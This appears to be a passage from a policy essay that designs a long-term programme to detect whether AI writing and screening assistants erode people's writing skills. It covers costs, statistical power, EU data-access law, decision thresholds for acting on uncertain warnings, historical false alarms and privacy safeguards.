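Before monitoring starts, the researchers publish an analysis plan. It names the main outcome, the comparison they will make, the pattern they expect if the assistants cause a decline, and how large a decline would trigger a response. Without this plan, they could search dozens of comparisons and report whichever one happened to show a decline. Because developers keep replacing their models, the plan defines exposure as access to whichever assistant is current, and the researchers log each version.

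| Part | Difficulty it addresses | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline test | No record of the starting point | $2.4 million, at $200 a test |
| Annual panel | Delay, and changes in who lives where | $21.6 million for nine more rounds, with replacements for people who leave |
| Lottery for dates and saturation | Rival explanations, and effects on non-users | Some areas wait six years for a useful service |
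| Group kept at low exposure | Few non-users left to compare | Payments, and harm to people who go without |
| Linked agent records | Many systems contribute | Privacy, and companies' cooperation |
| Published analysis plan | Results chosen after the fact | Little money, but less freedom to follow surprises |

### Where the programme could fail

The lottery decides only who gets the government's assistants, so people in the waiting areas can still use commercial ones. Suppose 70% of adults there use a writing assistant, compared with 85% in the areas that start first. With 40 areas in each group, and area averages that drift by about 0.1 standard deviations for unrelated reasons, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. But a 15-point gap in use would produce a difference that large only if moving from no use to universal use lowered the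 average by 0.42 standard deviations, so researchers would miss effects much smaller than that. An effect of 0.42 is about five times the effect of Facebook's arrival on students' mental health.

Paying volunteers to write without AI would create a bigger contrast. US students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks. At that rate, paying 1,000 people would cost about $770 each per year, or $7.7 million over ten years. Since people willing to do this are unusual, the researchers should recruit 2,000 of them and randomly choose half to be paid to write without AI. Even so, the comparison would measure only the effects of a person's own AI use.

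It's also hard to justify asking anyone to give up an AI tool for ten years. Someone who stops using a tool that all her colleagues use might lose a promotion, and people who have dyslexia or are learning a new language would lose the most. Excluding them would be kinder, but then the results wouldn't apply to them. Having people take one-year turns is easier to defend, but it can't reveal a slow effect.

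The lottery is easier to justify ethically while the government can't afford to launch everywhere at once. But if early results show that the service clearly helps or harms people, the researchers should stop the comparison, possibly just before the slower effects would have appeared.

People will also drop out. If 10% leave each year, only 39% of the original panel will remain for the tenth test. Those whose writing has worsened may be the least willing to take another test, which would make the remaining members look better than the population. The comparison between areas will also miss any nationwide effect.

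### What data researchers can demand in the EU

Chat histories from volunteers provide only part of the relevant data, and companies hold most of the rest. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, provides the strongest legal right to such data. Its Article 40 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that researchers have been able to request publicly visible data since 2023 and non-public data since October 2025. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and can request only the data they need to study systemic risks.

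The law firm Matheson describes the many steps involved in getting non-public data in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. A national regulator makes a first check, and the regulator in the company's home country (usually Ireland) then does a full assessment and sends the company a formal request. The company can propose changes, mediation may follow, and the regulator can withdraw access later. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had yet received any data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026).

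Researchers may have to sue to get even public data. The European Commission found that X, formerly Twitter, accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). A few months of access is enough to study an election but not to follow a panel for ten years.

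The right will soon apply to an AI company. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it's unclear how far it covers ordinary chats. This matters for the job-application case because people draft applications in ordinary chats. The DSA also has no category for large AI services as such (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). A screening assistant inside a company's personnel department is neither a platform nor a search engine, so Article 40 probably wouldn't help with the screening half of the case.

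It could help with other indirect effects. One of the earliest requests, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, is about whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. If they do, even people who never read the summaries could end up with fewer sources of news.

Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, argues that even complete platform data would reveal only what a system did, and not how it affected people. This seems right, and is the reason for linking records to a test of skills. Volunteers can obtain their own data under EU data protection law and pass it on, but TikTok's exports, for instance, were lists of links without the videos, and the links expired.

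### What AI law and official statistics cover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

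Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to work through a risk management process before they release or significantly update a model, and to track and report serious incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks this goes far beyond what the industry was doing, provided enough companies adopt it.

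The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company could add the slow loss of skills to that list, but it would still be judging its own model, mostly around the time of release. No company has a clear duty to assess the combined effects of its models and its competitors'.

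Official statistics measure AI use better than they trace its effects. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and the OECD has a research programme on AI, work and skills. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed, but this works only if employers know the answer and are willing to give it. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills comes closest to the programme above. It tests reading in about 30 countries, so it could help identify effects that spread across a whole country. However, its first two rounds were about a decade apart, and it doesn't test extended writing.

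Several other measures are only proposals. On 17 September 2026, the Commission published a draft EU Kids Act that would extend safety-by-design duties to chatbots and AI companions (Stephenson Harwood, *Data And Cyber Update*, 2026). In the UK, an expert taskforce has recommended steps toward more secure research access to social media data (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026). In the US Senate, a bill introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

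### When a doubtful warning justifies action

Suppose the programme issues a warning in its fifth year, before anyone can say with confidence what caused the decline. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report doesn't claim that one answer fits every risk.

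A simple calculation helps. Imagine that governments monitor 1,000 slow trends, and AI is doing serious harm in 50 of them (5%). The monitoring detects 80% of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. It produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so the chance that a warning is right is:

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Most warnings are wrong, but it can still make sense to act on them. If action costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm, p, satisfies:

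p > cost of action / loss prevented = 1 / 10 = 10%

Acting on all 135 warnings would cost 135 and prevent losses of 400. Without a warning, the chance of harm is only about 1%, so the same action would not be worth its cost.

If the remedy would prevent only 30% of the loss, it saves 3 units instead of 10. The threshold for using it then rises to 33%, so a warning of a 30% chance of harm no longer justifies it. Governments should therefore test remedies while they are still looking for the harm, since improving the remedy can matter as much as improving the warning.

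Permanent losses lower the threshold for acting. Suppose the skill never comes back, because the last people who could teach it have retired, and the loss is 40 instead of 10. With a fully effective remedy, the threshold falls to 2.5%, below the 5% base rate, so acting is worthwhile even before a warning arrives. With the remedy that prevents 30% of the loss, the threshold is about 8%, so a warning is enough to justify acting. Because anyone could justify almost any measure by claiming that the loss would be enormous, estimates of the loss need evidence as much as estimates of the probability do.

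### Acting without knowing the cause

The ministry may be sure that writing has got worse but unsure why. Suppose it gives a 25% chance that the cause is the feedback between writing and screening assistants, rather than phones, the curriculum or something else. Suppose also that stopping the screening assistants from learning from new letters would cost 1 unit, and would prevent a loss of 10 units if the feedback is to blame. The expected benefit is 2.5 units, which is more than the cost, so the ministry should go ahead. If the chance were 5%, the expected benefit would be 0.5 units, which is less than the cost, so the ministry should not.

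Supervised writing lessons would help whatever caused the decline. If they prevented 40% of the loss, they would save 4 units, and the ministry wouldn't need to identify the cause. Identifying the cause matters most when competing explanations call for different, expensive remedies.

Waiting is an option too. Suppose two more years of data would settle the question completely. If the harm is real, some damage occurs in the meantime, and the ministry then pays 1 to prevent the rest. With a 30% chance of harm and a remedy that works fully, the expected costs are:

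| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 3.0 |
| Act now | 1.0 |
| Wait two years, with damage of 2 if the harm is real | 0.9 |
| Wait two years, with permanent damage of 5 if the harm is real | 1.8 |
| Act now, and recover half the cost if the alarm proves false | 0.65 |

Waiting is slightly better than a measure the ministry can't undo if little damage occurs in the meantime, but much worse if the damage is large and permanent. The best choice is to act now with a measure the ministry can partly reverse, much like the small, flexible steps that Collingridge recommended. The last row applies only if the ministry really will withdraw the measure, and governments often don't. An expiry date would help, because the rule would then lapse unless somebody made the case for renewing it.

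### Late warnings and false alarms in the past

Past cases can help show how often precaution turns out to be a mistake. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, mostly cover hazards that governments left alone for too long. Asbestos is the standard example. A British factory inspector reported its harm in 1898, and Britain didn't ban the last common type until 1999.

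Critics of precaution reply that such collections leave out the false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for them and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk wasn't there. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, and in about another third the evidence was still unsettled. In some of the others, no government had acted.

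The four were a 1976 US swine flu programme, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The harm was mainly economic, but the action against swine flu also caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that fear of false alarms is misplaced. An article on the Cambridge Network website objects that their definition excludes most candidates and that "high confidence" was their own judgement. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30. More importantly, four out of 88 isn't a false-alarm rate. Calculating that rate would require listing all the precautions governments took, including those nobody complained about, and checking how many were unnecessary.

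The review shows that accusations of overreaction are often wrong. It also reports that some industry groups have manufactured doubt about evidence of harm. An AI company could similarly use a ten-year monitoring programme to argue that nobody should act until the final results are in. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, criticises scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept a causal link. Publishing in advance which findings will trigger action makes both kinds of delay harder.

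Environmental hazards may also be a poor guide to AI. People can usually find a substitute for a banned chemical, but restricting a writing assistant could take away help that some people can't get any other way. Rules can also favour companies large enough to comply with them. These harms of premature regulation should be included in the cost of action. If they raised it from 1 to 4, the threshold in the example would be 40%, and a warning of a 30% chance of harm wouldn't justify acting.

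Democratic erosion offers a closer comparison for gradual disempowerment. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) studied 25 countries where elected governments had gradually eroded democracy since 1990. Only four had recovered their original quality of democracy, and three of those recoveries were recent. This suggests that a slow loss of influence is hard to reverse, which favours acting early.

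But raising the alarm can make the problem worse. Venezuela's opposition called the 2004 recall vote fraudulent and boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which helped Hugo Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature. Somer and McCoy also warn that people who hear that they no longer live in a democracy may see no point in voting. Warnings about AI could likewise discourage people from practising their skills, so they should come with something people can do about losing those skills.

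### Could the monitoring itself do harm?

Monitoring needs sensitive data, and linking records makes that data much easier to trace to a person. Suppose the researchers remove names but keep each panel member's area, year of birth, sex and occupation. 120 areas, 50 birth years, two sexes and 100 occupations give 1.2 million possible combinations for 12,000 people, so most members would be the only person in the file with their combination. Anyone who knew those four facts about a neighbour on the panel could probably find her test scores and chat history.

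European law already sets some limits. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of EU data protection authorities, state that a very large platform that identifies systemic risks will likely have to formally assess the effects on data protection. They also recommend collecting as little data as possible. The programme could follow this principle by storing a few measures from each chat, such as whether the person asked for a draft or for comments on her own, and then deleting the text. This would protect people better, but later researchers couldn't check the chats for something nobody had thought of in 2027.

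A harder objection is that whoever runs the monitoring programme decides which harms to look for and when a decline counts as serious. A ministry that has replaced its staff with AI has a reason to avoid bad news, and so does a government that depends on AI companies for tax revenue. If the companies supply the records, they partly control what researchers can discover. In the theory of gradual disempowerment, these are the institutions that might stop responding to people, so leaving the measurement entirely to them would be unwise.

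Splitting control among several groups would reduce this risk. A statistical office could hold the test scores and a separate body the usage records. Researchers could then link the two in a secure facility that releases only totals. Universities with their own funding could have the right to publish without approval. Panel members could elect some of the people who decide which studies to allow. The linked file could have a fixed deletion date. These safeguards would cost money and slow the research, and a determined government could still override them.

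For a panel of 12,000 volunteers, I think the objection justifies these safeguards but not abandoning the programme. AI companies and large employers already hold far more data about far more people, and without independent monitoring only they could study it.
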